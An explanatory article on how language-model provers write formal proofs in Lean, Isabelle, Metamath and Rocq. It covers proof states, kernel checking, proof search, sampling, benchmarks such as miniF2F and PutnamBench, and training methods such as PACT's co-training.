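# How language-model provers generate formal proofs in proof assistants

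## Proof assistants, proof steps and how provers are scored

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every proof. Language-model provers mostly work with four of them: Isabelle, Lean, Metamath and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians use proof assistants to make sure that long arguments are correct. Engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification, and the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4 both have such proofs. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years, according to *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022).

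In a language-model prover, a neural network trained on text writes the proof and a proof assistant checks it. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presents an early example, GPT-f, which found short proofs that the Metamath community accepted into its main library. Ordinary mathematicians now use such tools. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes formalizing two joint papers in Lean within a month with the help of language models, after roughly ten hours of classes on the subject.

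Automatic theorem provers are much older than language-model provers. Programs such as E, Vampire and Z3 search for proofs by fixed procedures, without guidance from a human or a language model. They are fast on problems that fit their logic, but most accept only a restricted language, and harder mathematics involves too many possible deductions for them to search (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving*).

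### A proof worked to the end

Adding the same number to both sides of an inequality preserves it. Lample and colleagues use this fact about natural numbers as their opening illustration. In the syntax of Lean 4, the current version of Lean, the statement and a proof look like this:

```
example (n m k : Nat) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih =>
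    apply Nat.succ_le_succ
    exact ih
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement. It introduces three natural numbers, gives the name `h` to the assumption that n ≤ m, and puts the claim after the last colon. Everything after `by` is the proof.

Lean begins with one goal. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses the proof may use. Here the statement is n + k ≤ m + k and the hypothesis is `h`. The proof state consists of all the goals open at a given point in the proof. The user changes the state with tactics, commands that either close a goal or replace it with new ones. Each application of a tactic is a proof step.

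The first tactic, `induction k`, applies the usual principle that a claim holds for every natural number if it holds for 0 and passes from each k to k + 1. Lean replaces the single goal with two:

- The base case is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. Since n + 0 computes to n, this is the hypothesis `h`, and `exact h` closes it.
- The induction step is n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), with a new hypothesis `ih` stating that n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `apply Nat.succ_le_succ` uses a library lemma: if a ≤ b, then a + 1 ≤ b + 1. That leaves n + k ≤ m + k, which is exactly `ih`.

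No goals remain, so the proof is complete. The lemma `Nat.succ_le_succ` is a premise, the general word for any existing lemma, theorem or definition that a proof step uses. Drawn as a tree, with goals and tactics alternating, the proof has this shape:

```
n + k ≤ m + k
└─ induction k
   ├─ n + 0 ≤ m + 0
   │  └─ exact h                    (closed)
   └─ n + (k+1) ≤ m + (k+1)
      └─ apply Nat.succ_le_succ
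         └─ n + k ≤ m + k
            └─ exact ih             (closed)
```

The proof works backward, from the claim to known facts. People more often reason forward on paper, according to the Rocq documentation, but backward reasoning suits a machine because the goal narrows down what to try.

Both branches under `induction k` must close. A prover that finishes only the base case has shown only that n + 0 ≤ m + 0. When several tactics apply to the same goal, however, one that works is enough. Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023) put this in general terms in *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*. A state O is a set of obligations, each a pair (g, h) of a goal and the assumptions available for proving it. A function T(O, a) gives the result of running tactic a in state O, which is either a new set of obligations or an error message. A proof is a sequence of tactics that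 leads from the initial state to the empty set.

A tactic can run without error and still turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. In an example from the Lean tutorial, the goal 2 + 3 = 5 is true by computation, but the tactic `generalize` can replace the 3 with an arbitrary number x, and the new goal, 2 + x = 5, has no proof. Lample and colleagues report that language models often produce such steps, and a prover can spend much of its effort on goals that cannot be proved.

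### Why the author does not matter

Tactics are programs, some of them large, and programs have bugs. Proof assistants deal with this by giving the final say to a small component, the kernel. In Lean and Rocq a tactic never declares a theorem true. It builds a piece of a proof term, an expression in a very plain core language. Statements are types in that language, and a proof of a statement is an expression of the matching type. With its annotations left out, the term behind the example above is

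```
fun n m k h => Nat.rec h (fun k ih => Nat.succ_le_succ ih) k
```

This is a function that takes three numbers and a proof that n ≤ m, and returns a proof that n + k ≤ m + k. `Nat.rec` is Lean's built-in form of induction. The kernel computes the type of the whole expression and compares it with the statement. If they don't match, it rejects the proof, whichever tactic produced it.

In this design, which the Rocq manual calls the de Bruijn criterion, a small trusted core checks the output of a much larger system. A user can install a complicated tactic from a stranger because a fault in the tactic leads at worst to a rejected proof. A language model can likewise make thousands of wrong proposals and waste only computing time. Users also don't all have to rely on the same kernel. According to *What is the kernel?*, an introduction to Lean's checker, Lean can export its proof terms, and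 its core language is small enough for outsiders to write their own checkers.

A proof that the kernel accepts still requires some trust. The kernel could have a bug, and the Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones designed to find such weaknesses. A more ordinary danger is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant, in which case the kernel will certify a proof of the wrong statement.

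### Four systems and three libraries

Metamath has one rule, substitution. A proof step consists of a theorem from the library and the expressions that replace its variables, chosen so that the theorem's conclusion becomes identical to the goal. The theorem's hypotheses, after the same substitutions, become the new goals. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, Polu and Sutskever apply the transitivity of equality with 4 + 1 in the middle. This leaves 3 + 2 = 4 + 1, which needs further steps, and 4 + 1 = 5, which is the definition of 5. A verifier for such a system takes only several hundred lines of code. But Polu and Sutskever estimate that a Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times the size of its informal original, compared with 1 to 3 times in Rocq, Lean or the similar system HOL Light.

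Isabelle proofs can read almost like textbook proofs, because they state the intermediate claims in the text, so a person can follow them without running them. To show that √2 is irrational, the user assumes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms, then writes that 2b² = a², so a is even, so b is even, which is a contradiction. The user need not justify each line by hand. Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer passes the claim to external automatic provers, along with hundreds of possibly useful premises, and uses Isabelle's kernel to rebuild any proof they find. Such tools are called hammers, and *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this proof to illustrate them.

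Lean and Rocq are both based on the calculus of inductive constructions, a dependent type theory, and their users normally write proofs as lists of tactics. These scripts are short but hard to read on paper because the goals appear only when the proof assistant runs them. Many tactics automate substantial reasoning. In Lean, `ring` proves algebraic identities, `norm_num` settles numerical claims and `linarith` finds contradictions among linear inequalities. Most Lean provers up to 2023 targeted Lean 3, whose proofs do not run in Lean 4.

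A prover's score can depend heavily on the proof assistant it uses. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) ran the GPT-f method in Metamath and in Lean on formal versions of the same school and competition problems, with the same search budget. Given eight attempts per problem, it proved 1.6% of the test problems in Metamath and 29.2% in Lean. They credit Lean's tactics for most of the gap. For example, to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2, the model wrote a single line that called the tactic `nlinarith` with the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are not negative, and the tactic completed the proof. A simple program that tried a fixed list of Lean tactics, with no model, proved 18.0%, so a good part of the Lean score came from the automation alone.

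Each system has a large library that provides premises for new proofs and training examples for models. Metamath's library, set.mm, contains about 38,000 proofs built up from the axioms of set theory. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs contains more than 200,000 theorems about mathematics, software and hardware. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) extracted 98,734 theorems from Lean's library, mathlib, which Taylor reports had grown past two million lines of code by November 2026.

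### Propose, check, search

Most provers of the early 2020s run the same loop:

1. The prover gives the text of an open goal to the language model, which in this role is a step generator. (Papers often call it the policy.)
2. The model samples a number of candidate proof steps.
3. The proof assistant runs each one and returns an error, a set of new goals, or the news that nothing is left to prove.
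4. A search procedure records the results and picks the goal to work on next.

The loop ends when a tree has no open goals or the budget runs out. Steps 1 to 3 are one expansion of a goal. The model doesn't need to be reliable, because one good step among 32 samples is enough to move the proof forward.

Seven systems from 2020 to 2023 established most of the techniques in use since. GPT-f (2020) brought the loop to Metamath, using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and a search that favors the steps the model rates most probable. PACT (2021), introduced by Han, Rute and colleagues in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, adapted the method to Lean and added training tasks mined from proof terms. Thor (2022) trained a model for Isabelle to recognize when to call Sledgehammer instead of writing the next step itself. HyperTree Proof Search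 (2022), for Metamath and Lean, replaced the simple search with one based on the game-playing program AlphaZero and kept training the model during the search.

Baldur (2023), by First and Ringer, uses one model to write a whole Isabelle proof in one output, rather than step by step, and a second model to repair failed proofs using Isabelle's error messages. ReProver (2023), part of Yang and colleagues' LeanDojo toolkit for Lean, looks up relevant premises in mathlib before writing each step. COPRA (2023), by Thakur and colleagues, repeatedly prompts the general-purpose model GPT-4, feeding back errors from Lean or Rocq, without training it on proofs.

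### Attempts and test sets

The standard score is pass@k, the share of theorems that a prover proves in at least one of k attempts. It rises with k, sometimes steeply. If a prover has probability p of proving a theorem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its probability of proving the theorem within k attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With a 5% chance per attempt, it proves the theorem within 64 attempts about 96% of the time. So it is hard to estimate a prover's pass@64 from its pass@1, or the reverse.

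The size of an attempt also varies. For GPT-f in its usual setting, one attempt is a search of up to 128 expansions with 32 samples each, or at most 4,096 proposed steps. For Baldur it is one written proof, and for COPRA it is up to 60 queries to GPT-4 in most experiments. Thakur and colleagues therefore report pass@k-with-n-queries, which also limits the number of model calls in each attempt. Lample and colleagues use another measure, the cumulative pass rate, which is the share of theorems proved at least once during training, when the prover practices on the same statements it is scored on.

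The theorems come from five main sources:

- Held-out library theorems are part of a library that researchers set aside before training, about 1,000 theorems from set.mm for GPT-f and 3,071 from mathlib for PACT. The prover may use only results that stand earlier in the library, since it could otherwise cite the theorem it has to prove. Yang and colleagues also built a harder split, whose test proofs need premises that no training proof uses.
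- PISA is a dataset of Isabelle proofs, and its test theorems come from the Archive of Formal Proofs. Jiang and colleagues scored Thor on 3,000 of them, First and Ringer scored Baldur on 6,336.
- miniF2F consists of 488 problems, half for validation and half for testing, from mathematical olympiads, other school competitions and course exercises. It covers Lean, Metamath and Isabelle. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the formal and the informal version in more than half of the problems, and published a corrected set.
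- ProofNet, by Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), has 371 statements in Lean 3, mostly from undergraduate textbooks, each with its informal statement and proof.
- PutnamBench takes its problems from the William Lowell Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, formalized 640 of them in Lean 4 and Isabelle and 412 in Rocq, and the Lean part had grown to 660 by the time of *Ax-Prover* (2025).

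miniF2F and PutnamBench treat "find all x such that" problems differently. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and finding the answer can be most of the difficulty. miniF2F writes the answer into the statement, so the prover only has to confirm it. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate, and researchers can choose whether to reveal it.

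## How a language model writes the next proof step

A language model writes a proof step by continuing a text. GPT-f, Polu and Sutskever's Metamath prover, starts from a line containing the word GOAL, the goal itself and the word PROOFSTEP. It then writes the step one token (a short piece of text) at a time until it produces an end marker. By 2022 most language-model provers worked this way, as Jiang and colleagues note, though they differed in what they put before the step.

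### The missing term in 3 + 2 = 5

For the goal 3 + 2 = 5, the complete text looks like this, with line breaks added:

```
GOAL [[]] |- ( 3 + 2 ) = 5
PROOFSTEP [[ |- A = B |- B = C ]] |- A = C
  {{ A : ( 3 + 2 ) }}
  {{ B : ( 4 + 1 ) }}
  {{ C : 5 }}
```

The double square brackets hold hypotheses, and this goal has none. The sign `|-` means the statement after it is provable. The step consists of the transitivity theorem, written out in full, followed by the expressions that replace its variables. It leaves the two goals described earlier, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The step that proves the second goal is `[[]] |- ( 4 + 1 ) = 5`, which has no hypotheses and no variables to replace.

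An ordinary program could have filled in A and C by unification, a mechanical procedure that matches the pattern A = C against 3 + 2 = 5 and so sets A to 3 + 2 and C to 5. But B does not occur in the conclusion, so any well-formed expression for B makes a valid step. Choosing 7 leaves the goals 3 + 2 = 7 and 7 = 5, which are both false. Choosing 5 leaves the original goal and 5 = 5. Polu and Sutskever tried a language model mainly because a prover needs good guesses for such terms.

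In a larger example, GPT-f proved that if n and (n + 1)/2 are natural numbers, then n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m. It began with the rule that if P implies Q, P implies R, and Q and R together imply S, then P implies S. The goal fixes P and S, but the model had to supply Q and R. For Q it wrote that (n − 1)/2 is a natural number, and for R that n = 2 · (n − 1)/2 + 1, so (n − 1)/2 is the m the theorem asks for. Such terms are not always original. In a proof that n − m is a natural number whenever n ≥ m, the model supplied a condition that appears word for word in a library theorem, which Polu and Sutskever attribute to memorization.

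GPT-f also writes out the theorem and the substitutions that matching could recover, which is unnecessary. Lample and colleagues, who built HyperTree Proof Search, rearranged the Metamath output to avoid this. Their model first writes the theorem's label and the substitutions that matching cannrecover, followed by a marker. In the training examples, the theorem's statement and the predictable substitutions come after the marker, but during a search the program stops the model there. For 2 + 2 = 4, the model can use the theorem `eqtr4i`, which derives A = C from A = B and C = B. It then needs to write only that label and the value 2 + (1 + 1) for B. Stopping at the marker saves time and prevents the model from spoiling a good step by getting a predictable substitution wrong. Lample and colleagues kept the rest in the training text because the additional task of predicting it reduces overfitting,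 in which a model fits its training examples too closely.

GPT-f's network is a decoder-only transformer, which predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The largest in the main experiments had 36 layers and 774 million parameters. Each training window of 2,048 tokens held a single goal and its proof step, and the unused remainder didn't count toward the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. To decide when to stop training, Polu and Sutskever tracked the loss on held-out theorems, counting only the tokens of the step because the prover never has to write the goal. Larger models did somewhat better. Without pre-training on other text, a model with about 160 million parameters proved 29.0% of the validation theorems, and one with about 700 million proved 31.6%. Pre-training, discussed in the next section, helped more than the increase in size.

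### Free text in place of a list of moves

Han and colleagues describe two designs used by many earlier provers for tactic-based proof assistants, neither of which can compose arbitrary new terms. TacticToe and Tactician look up similar tactics in the training proofs and adapt them, for example by swapping in variables from the current goal. HOList, ASTactic and Proverbot9001 choose a command from a fixed list, and separate components then select its arguments from the available lemmas, hypotheses or variables. These provers therefore cannot prove that some real number x satisfies x + 3 = 0 by supplying −3.

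PACT, Han and colleagues' own prover, writes the whole tactic as a string, so it can produce anything that a person could type. It proved one test theorem with this line:

```
simpa [le_antisymm_iff, norm_nonneg] using @norm_eq_zero α _ g
```

The line combines an automation command, two lemmas for it to use and a small proof term. The string `@norm_eq_zero` does not appear in the training data. PACT can also chain several commands into one proof step with semicolons.

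The Metamath provers before GPT-f used three separate networks to rate goals, select theorems and write substitutions. The best of them, MetaGen-IL, proved 21.2% of the validation theorems, while a GPT-f model with 160 million parameters, trained on the same kind of library proofs, proved 29.2%. Polu and Sutskever attribute some of the improvement to GPT-f's simpler design. However, their model had about 500 times as many parameters and used more computation, so the comparison cannot show how much the text format contributed.

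A language model writes tactics as free text. Infinitely many tactics apply to a Lean goal, so the prover can't list them all the way a chess program lists legal moves. It has to sample them instead. Lample and colleagues point out that when every sample at a goal fails, the failures don't show where to look for better ones. The goal may be unprovable, or the model may have missed a tactic that works.

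### Sampling, filtering and the cost of mistakes

For each goal GPT-f samples 32 steps at temperature 1.0. The temperature T controls how closely the sampler follows the model's preferences. If the model gives token i the score $z_i$, the sampler picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. Jiang and colleagues found that Thor proved 57.0% of its test theorems at a temperature of 1.2 and 55.7% at 1.0, a difference of about 40 theorems in 3,000. For each proof search, Lample and colleagues drew the temperature at random between 0.8 and 2.0 and the number of samples from 8, 16, 32 and 48. They reasoned that an overconfident model needs more variety, and that a short proof that uses a rare tactic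 needs more samples per goal than a long proof that uses common tactics.

Other provers do not use random sampling. ReProver uses beam search, which extends partial texts one token at a time and keeps the 64 most probable at each step. The candidates are all different, but running the search again on the same input produces the same ones.

According to Polu and Sutskever, sampling too few steps per goal makes the results vary from run to run, while sampling too many can spread the search over shallow alternatives. More samples also take more computing time. All 32 samples continue the same prompt, so the hardware can process them together, but each may run to hundreds of tokens, and a standard evaluation of the 700-million-parameter model took about 1,000 GPU hours. Lample and colleagues made sampling faster without hurting the results by using a 12-layer encoder to read the goal and a smaller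 6-layer decoder to write the step.

The prover then removes candidates in several passes:

- GPT-f deletes duplicates before it runs anything. Lample and colleagues also merge tactics that differ in wording but leave the same goals, and in Lean they keep the fastest.
- A parser rejects strings that break the grammar. GPT-f has its own parser for Metamath, and PACT uses Lean's.
- The proof assistant runs what remains and rejects steps that raise an error or take too long. PACT allows five seconds per tactic.

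Most candidate steps fail. Jiang and colleagues tested a language model without the hammer used in Thor and found that 28.2% of its steps that named no premises advanced the proof, compared with 1.9% of those that named some. Part of a failed step may still be usable. A single Lean command can list several rewrites to carry out in order, and Han and colleagues found that such commands succeed much more often when only the longest run of rewrites that works is kept.

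A valid step that leads nowhere wastes far more time than an invalid one, which only has to be written and rejected. If GPT-f writes 7 for B in the proof of 3 + 2 = 5, Metamath accepts the step, and the false goals 3 + 2 = 7 and 7 = 5 are added to the queue. Expanding both uses another 64 samples and two of the 128 expansions in a standard search, and any valid steps found for them add more goals. Lample and colleagues observe that a weak move in chess need not lose the game, and that the play after it can still be informative. In a proof, however, an unprovable goal cannot become provable later.

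A program can detect some useless steps without a model. COPRA, by Thakur and colleagues, compares each new proof state with the earlier states on its current path. If every goal of an earlier state reappears in the new one, with the same hypotheses or fewer, the step has made nothing easier, so COPRA rejects it. The check would catch the choice of 5 for B, which brings back the original goal, but it would miss the choice of 7.

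### What goes into the prompt

The provers from 2020 to 2023 gave their models increasing amounts of information:

| Prover | Text before the step | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | one goal | a theorem and its substitutions |
| PACT | all open goals with their hypotheses | one tactic, or several in a chain |
| Thor | the previous step and the proof state | a step, or a call to Sledgehammer |
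| HyperTree Proof Search | one goal, or several that depend on each other | a theorem label and substitutions, or a tactic |
| ReProver | the proof state and retrieved premises | one tactic |
| COPRA | the proof state, earlier steps, failed steps and the last error | one tactic |

In Metamath, a model needs only one goal as input because a step depends only on that goal and the theorems already proved. GPT-f's prompt does not list those theorems, so the model must have learned them in training. In Lean, goals can depend on one another through metavariables, which are holes in a proof that a later step will fill. For example, if the goal is a ≤ c and the prover applies the transitivity of ≤ without naming a middle term, Lean leaves the goals a ≤ ?b and ?b ≤ c. If the prover then closes the first with a hypothesis that a ≤ 5, the second becomes 5 ≤ c. A model can therefore choose the middle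 term later in Lean, while in Metamath it must do so immediately. But a model that receives only one of the two goals cannot take into account how its choice affects the other.

PACT handles this by keeping GPT-f's keywords and putting the entire tactic state after GOAL. Lample and colleagues instead separate the goals that share no metavariables and give the model each part by itself. Separating them also lets a search reuse work when the same goal turns up twice.

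Jiang and colleagues added the previous proof step to Thor's prompt, thinking it would show where the proof is heading. Thor proved 57.0% of the test theorems with this addition and 53.6% when trained without it. Adding premises helped Yang and colleagues' ReProver by a similar amount. On their own test set, it proved 51.2% of the theorems, compared with 47.6% for the same design without retrieval. ReProver's retriever, described in a later section, picks 100 premises from the library, but few of them fit in the model's input. Yang and colleagues cut that input to 2,300 tokens, and each token is only one byte because their model, ByT5, reads text byte by byte. They chose ByT5 because Lean code is full of mathematical symbols that can confuse models with fixed vocabularies.

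They also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, as a step generator. The prompt gave it the theorem's name, its file and the current state, and asked for exactly 35 different tactics, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program removed the invalid tactics, and the same kind of search as ReProver's used the rest. This prover proved 29.0% of the test theorems, but GPT-4 may well have seen the library's proofs in training, and the theorem's name could have helped it recall them. COPRA got better results from GPT-4 by asking for one tactic at a time and telling it about earlier errors, as the section on general-purpose models describes.

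### Single steps in 2025 and 2026

Some recent provers have the model write the whole proof at once. A prompt from *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) contains the file up to the gap for the proof, the text after the gap, and search results from mathlib. The model has to write a short plan, then a single code block containing the complete proof, with any helper results proved inside it.

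Others still write one tactic at a time. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) names two from 2025: BFS-Prover, which trains on preferences between tactics for the same state, and LeanProgress, which adds a model that predicts how far a proof has come. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) describes a Lean prover that uses beam search to generate 32 candidates for each state, each under 256 tokens. It runs them in order of average log-probability per token, so long tactics are not ranked low just for their length. An attempt has at most 100 expansions and therefore proposes at most 3,200 steps, compared with 4,096 in GPT-f's usual setting.

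The prompts of this group have tended to get shorter. *NanoProof* (2026), an open prover for Lean 4, follows Lample and colleagues in splitting the state into separate goals where metavariables allow it. A Lean tactic typically acts only on the first open goal, so the others are often irrelevant to the next step. *LeanTree* (2025) is a tool that performs this split because a proof state can grow without limit during a search, and a model can choose a tactic more easily when it sees a single goal. *Nazrin* (2026), a neural prover for Lean 4, also separates the choice of goal from the choice of tactic.

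A general-purpose model can work in small steps by writing structured data instead of a proof language's usual text. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model send each operation as JSON, a data format that such models already use to call tools. The proof is a tree, and the model fills an empty place in it with one or more operations. In the paper's example, about inserting an element into a sorted tree, the first operation is an induction. Isabelle runs it and returns the two resulting cases with their hypotheses, each with an empty place for its proof. The model can fill the easy case with an operation named "Obvious", which passes it to automatic provers. By contrast, an agent that edits a proof as a text file usually has to request the goals separately, by line number, and every edit shifts the lines below it. With the model GPT 6 sol,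 the paper's agent proved every miniF2F problem in a single attempt, at an average cost of $0.17 per problem.

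## Training data taken from human proofs

The first provers learned to generate proof steps from examples, nearly all taken from handwritten libraries. Polu and Sutskever extracted about 3 million steps from the 38,000 theorems of Metamath's library, set.mm. With a few synthetic proofs added, the training set came to about 1 billion tokens. Lean's library yielded less, partly because one Lean tactic can do the work of dozens of Metamath steps. Lample and colleagues had 144,000 goal-tactic pairs from 24,000 theorems to train HyperTree Proof Search in Lean. Libraries also grow slowly. Han and colleagues cite an estimate from 2000 that a megabyte of formalized mathematics takes 2.5 person-years to write.

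A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can nearly memorize a data set of this size, so it soon overfits, and its loss on held-out theorems starts to rise. Han and colleagues' 837-million-parameter model reached this point after 1 billion tokens when they trained it on human tactics alone. Larger models usually perform better because they can learn more from their training data, but here there was little more to learn. In 2024, Li and colleagues judged that the 250,000 proofs in Isabelle's archive and the 140,000 in mathlib were a decent amount of data for models with a few billion parameters but too little for models with hundreds of billions.

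### Pre-training on other text

Pre-training exposes a model to other text before it trains on formal proofs. Polu and Sutskever started with 260 billion tokens of general web text. Some models then trained on another 16 billion tokens, either of GitHub code or of a mixture they named WebMath, which is equal parts GitHub code, arXiv mathematics papers, and Math StackExchange questions and answers. Every model then trained on the same Metamath steps. The table gives the share of about 1,000 validation theorems that each model proved in four attempts.

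| Pre-training | 160M parameters | 700M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web text, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Web text, then WebMath | 34.8% | 42.6% |

Pre-training helped the larger model about twice as much as the smaller one. Going from 160 to 700 million parameters added 2.6 percentage points without pre-training and 7.8 points with all of it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, also pre-trained on WebMath, did no better, proving 42.4%. Polu and Sutskever suggest that the Metamath data may have been too small for it, or that the validation theorems may not be evenly spread in difficulty, but they did not test either explanation.

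It is also unclear what the models carried over. Polu and Sutskever concede that much of it may be shallow knowledge of syntax, but they take WebMath's advantage over code alone as a sign of something more. That advantage is weak evidence, since it is only one percentage point, or about ten theorems. Lample and colleagues got better results from arXiv papers alone than from arXiv papers mixed with code, StackExchange or web text. Han and colleagues point out that Lean's theorem names are built from mathematical phrases, such as `affine.simplex.dist_circumcenter_eq_circumradius`, so a model that has read about circumcenters may find the right lemma more easily. They also found formal proofs from the HOL family of proof assistants in the web text.

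Provers still start this way. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, which was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on about 300,000 state-tactic pairs from mathlib. Pre-training took 3 million updates, while fine-tuning took 500, or about seven passes over the pairs. AlphaProof then practiced on autoformalized statements, 80 million of them according to Nature Asia. *NanoProof* uses the same method at a much smaller scale, pre-training on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code and then fine-tuning on 258,000 proof steps.

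### Synthetic arithmetic and algebra

Set.mm contains few routine exercises, and Metamath has no tactic that does arithmetic. Proving the sum of two numbers of up to nine digits takes 48 steps on average, and proving a division takes 93. Polu and Sutskever therefore wrote programs that produce such proofs. One follows the school methods for addition and multiplication and records each step as a Metamath theorem. Another starts from an identity such as A = A and rewrites it several times with randomly chosen rules, for example that multiplication distributes over addition. This gives equations such as (AA)² = A²AA and their proofs.

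Polu and Sutskever added 400 synthetic proofs, containing about 23,000 steps, or roughly 1% of the training data. The 700-million-parameter model then proved 76% of new nine-digit additions, up from 12%. Its success rate rose from 5% to 32% on divisions, from 7% to 82% on algebraic equations, and from 40.3% to 42.6% on library theorems. The smaller model gained less than one percentage point on library theorems. When Polu and Sutskever raised the synthetic share to 5%, performance on library theorems fell. They were most interested in how few examples the model needed, since a person could write a hundred proofs by hand to teach a model a new skill.

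However, the new test problems came from the same programs as the training problems. Lample and colleagues tested how well such training generalizes in Equations, a small proving environment they built for mathematical identities and inequalities. After training on random synthetic theorems, their model could prove every theorem of that kind. But it proved at most 36% of 160 textbook-style identities, such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh(x)³ − 3cosh(x), until it began learning from its own proof searches. Synthetic theorems were still useful as a supplement. When Lample and colleagues translated them into Lean and added them to the other training data, their prover solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems in 64 attempts, compared with 38.5% without them, a difference of about six problems.

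### How PACT cuts up a proof term

Han and colleagues extracted more training data from the proofs they already had by using proof terms, which record what Lean's tactics worked out by searching. In one of their examples, the human proof of Peirce's law, ((P → Q) → P) → P, has four tactics and so gives four training examples. The last tactic, `tauto!`, finishes the proof automatically, and from that example a model can learn only that `tauto!` works on such a goal. The proof term contains the lemmas that `tauto!` used, including `absurd` and `decidable.not_imp`, and gives dozens of examples.

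PACT goes through a proof term and makes a cut at every sub-term. Take the theorem that if two integers a and b differ, then a − b is not 0. Lean 3 stores this proof of it:

```
λ (a b : ℤ) (h : a ≠ b),
  id (λ (hab : a - b = 0), h (int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab))
```

The term assumes that a − b = 0 and calls this assumption `hab`. A library lemma turns `hab` into a proof that a = b, which contradicts the hypothesis `h`. Now remove the last piece, `int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab`. Lean can work out what has to fill the hole, namely a proof of a = b, and which variables and hypotheses are available there. Together these make up an ordinary proof state, and the removed piece is a correct answer to it. Three of the resulting training examples look like this, with line breaks added:

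```
GOAL a b : ℤ, h : a ≠ b, hab : a - b = 0 ⊢ a = b
NEXTLEMMA apply (int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero)

GOAL a b : ℤ, h : a ≠ b, hab : a - b = 0 ⊢ a = b
PROOFTERM exact (int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab)

RESULT λ (a b : ℤ) (h : a ≠ b), id (λ (hab : a - b = 0), h PREDICT)
SKIPPROOF int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab
```

In each case the model has to produce the text after the second keyword. At every cut PACT also records which premises and hypotheses the removed piece uses. Here it uses `hab` but not `h`. Han and colleagues made nine tasks from this material:

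| Task | Input | Output | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next lemma | proof state | the first lemma applied | 2.5 million |
| Proof term | proof state | the removed piece | 2.9 million |
| Skip-proof | the term with a hole | the removed piece | 1.7 million |
| Type prediction | the term with a hole | the type of the removed piece | 1.7 million |
| State elaboration | proof state | the same state with all hidden detail | 346,000 |
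| Term elaboration | proof term | the same term with all hidden detail | 1.0 million |
| Premise classification | proof state and one premise | whether the removed piece uses the premise | 9.3 million |
| Hypothesis classification | proof state | the hypotheses and variables that the piece uses | 2.0 million |
| Theorem naming | a statement | its name in the library | 32,000 |

That is about 21 million examples, from a library that gave only 128,000 human tactic steps. They are noisier than the human steps. Lean leaves out the deepest parts when printing a long term, so some of the printed terms are not valid Lean. Most are also wordier than what a person would write. Each task therefore has its own keyword, and during a proof search the prompt ends in PROOFSTEP, the keyword for human tactics.

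### Training on everything at once

Han and colleagues shuffled the tactic examples together with those from the nine other tasks, without giving any task extra weight, so that the model kept learning the other tasks while it learned tactics. This is the "co-training" in PACT's name. If the model had trained on the nine tasks first, it would still have overfit once it reached the 128,000 tactic steps. With co-training, it trained on 71 billion tokens before its held-out loss on tactics stopped improving, compared with 1 billion for tactics alone.

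The comparison of the two orders used the 3,071 held-out mathlib theorems. Every model had 837 million parameters and was pretrained on web text and WebMath. Each proof search was limited to 512 expansions and ten minutes, and each pass rate is an average of three runs.

| Training after WebMath | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Tactics only | 32.2% |
| Next lemma and proof term, then tactics | 39.8% |
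| All nine tasks, then tactics | 44.0% |
| Next lemma and proof term together with tactics | 40.0% |
| The other seven tasks together with tactics | 46.0% |
| All nine tasks together with tactics | 48.4% |

A search that tried a fixed list of tactics, without a model, proved 9.9%. With the full PACT training, models of 121, 163 and 837 million parameters proved 35.1%, 39.8% and 48.4%. The smallest PACT model did better than a model seven times its size trained only on tactics. PACT also made the model better at writing several tactics in one chained step, although no such chains occur in the nine tasks. More than a third of the proofs it found were shorter than the human ones, and a sample of them led to 19 changes to mathlib.

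### What might explain the gain

Any extra training task could help simply by slowing overfitting. To check this, Han and colleagues trained a model on tactics alone with 15% dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network at each training step. The model proved 33.6% of theorems, only slightly more than the 32.2% proved without dropout. This rules out the simplest version of the overfitting explanation, at least at this dropout rate.

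A model that finished the nine tasks before starting on tactics still proved 44.0% of theorems, even though the tasks could no longer limit overfitting by then. So about 12 of the 16 points that PACT adds seem to come from what the model learned in those tasks. The other four fit Han and colleagues' explanation that the tasks both teach the model something useful and keep it from overfitting while it learns tactics.

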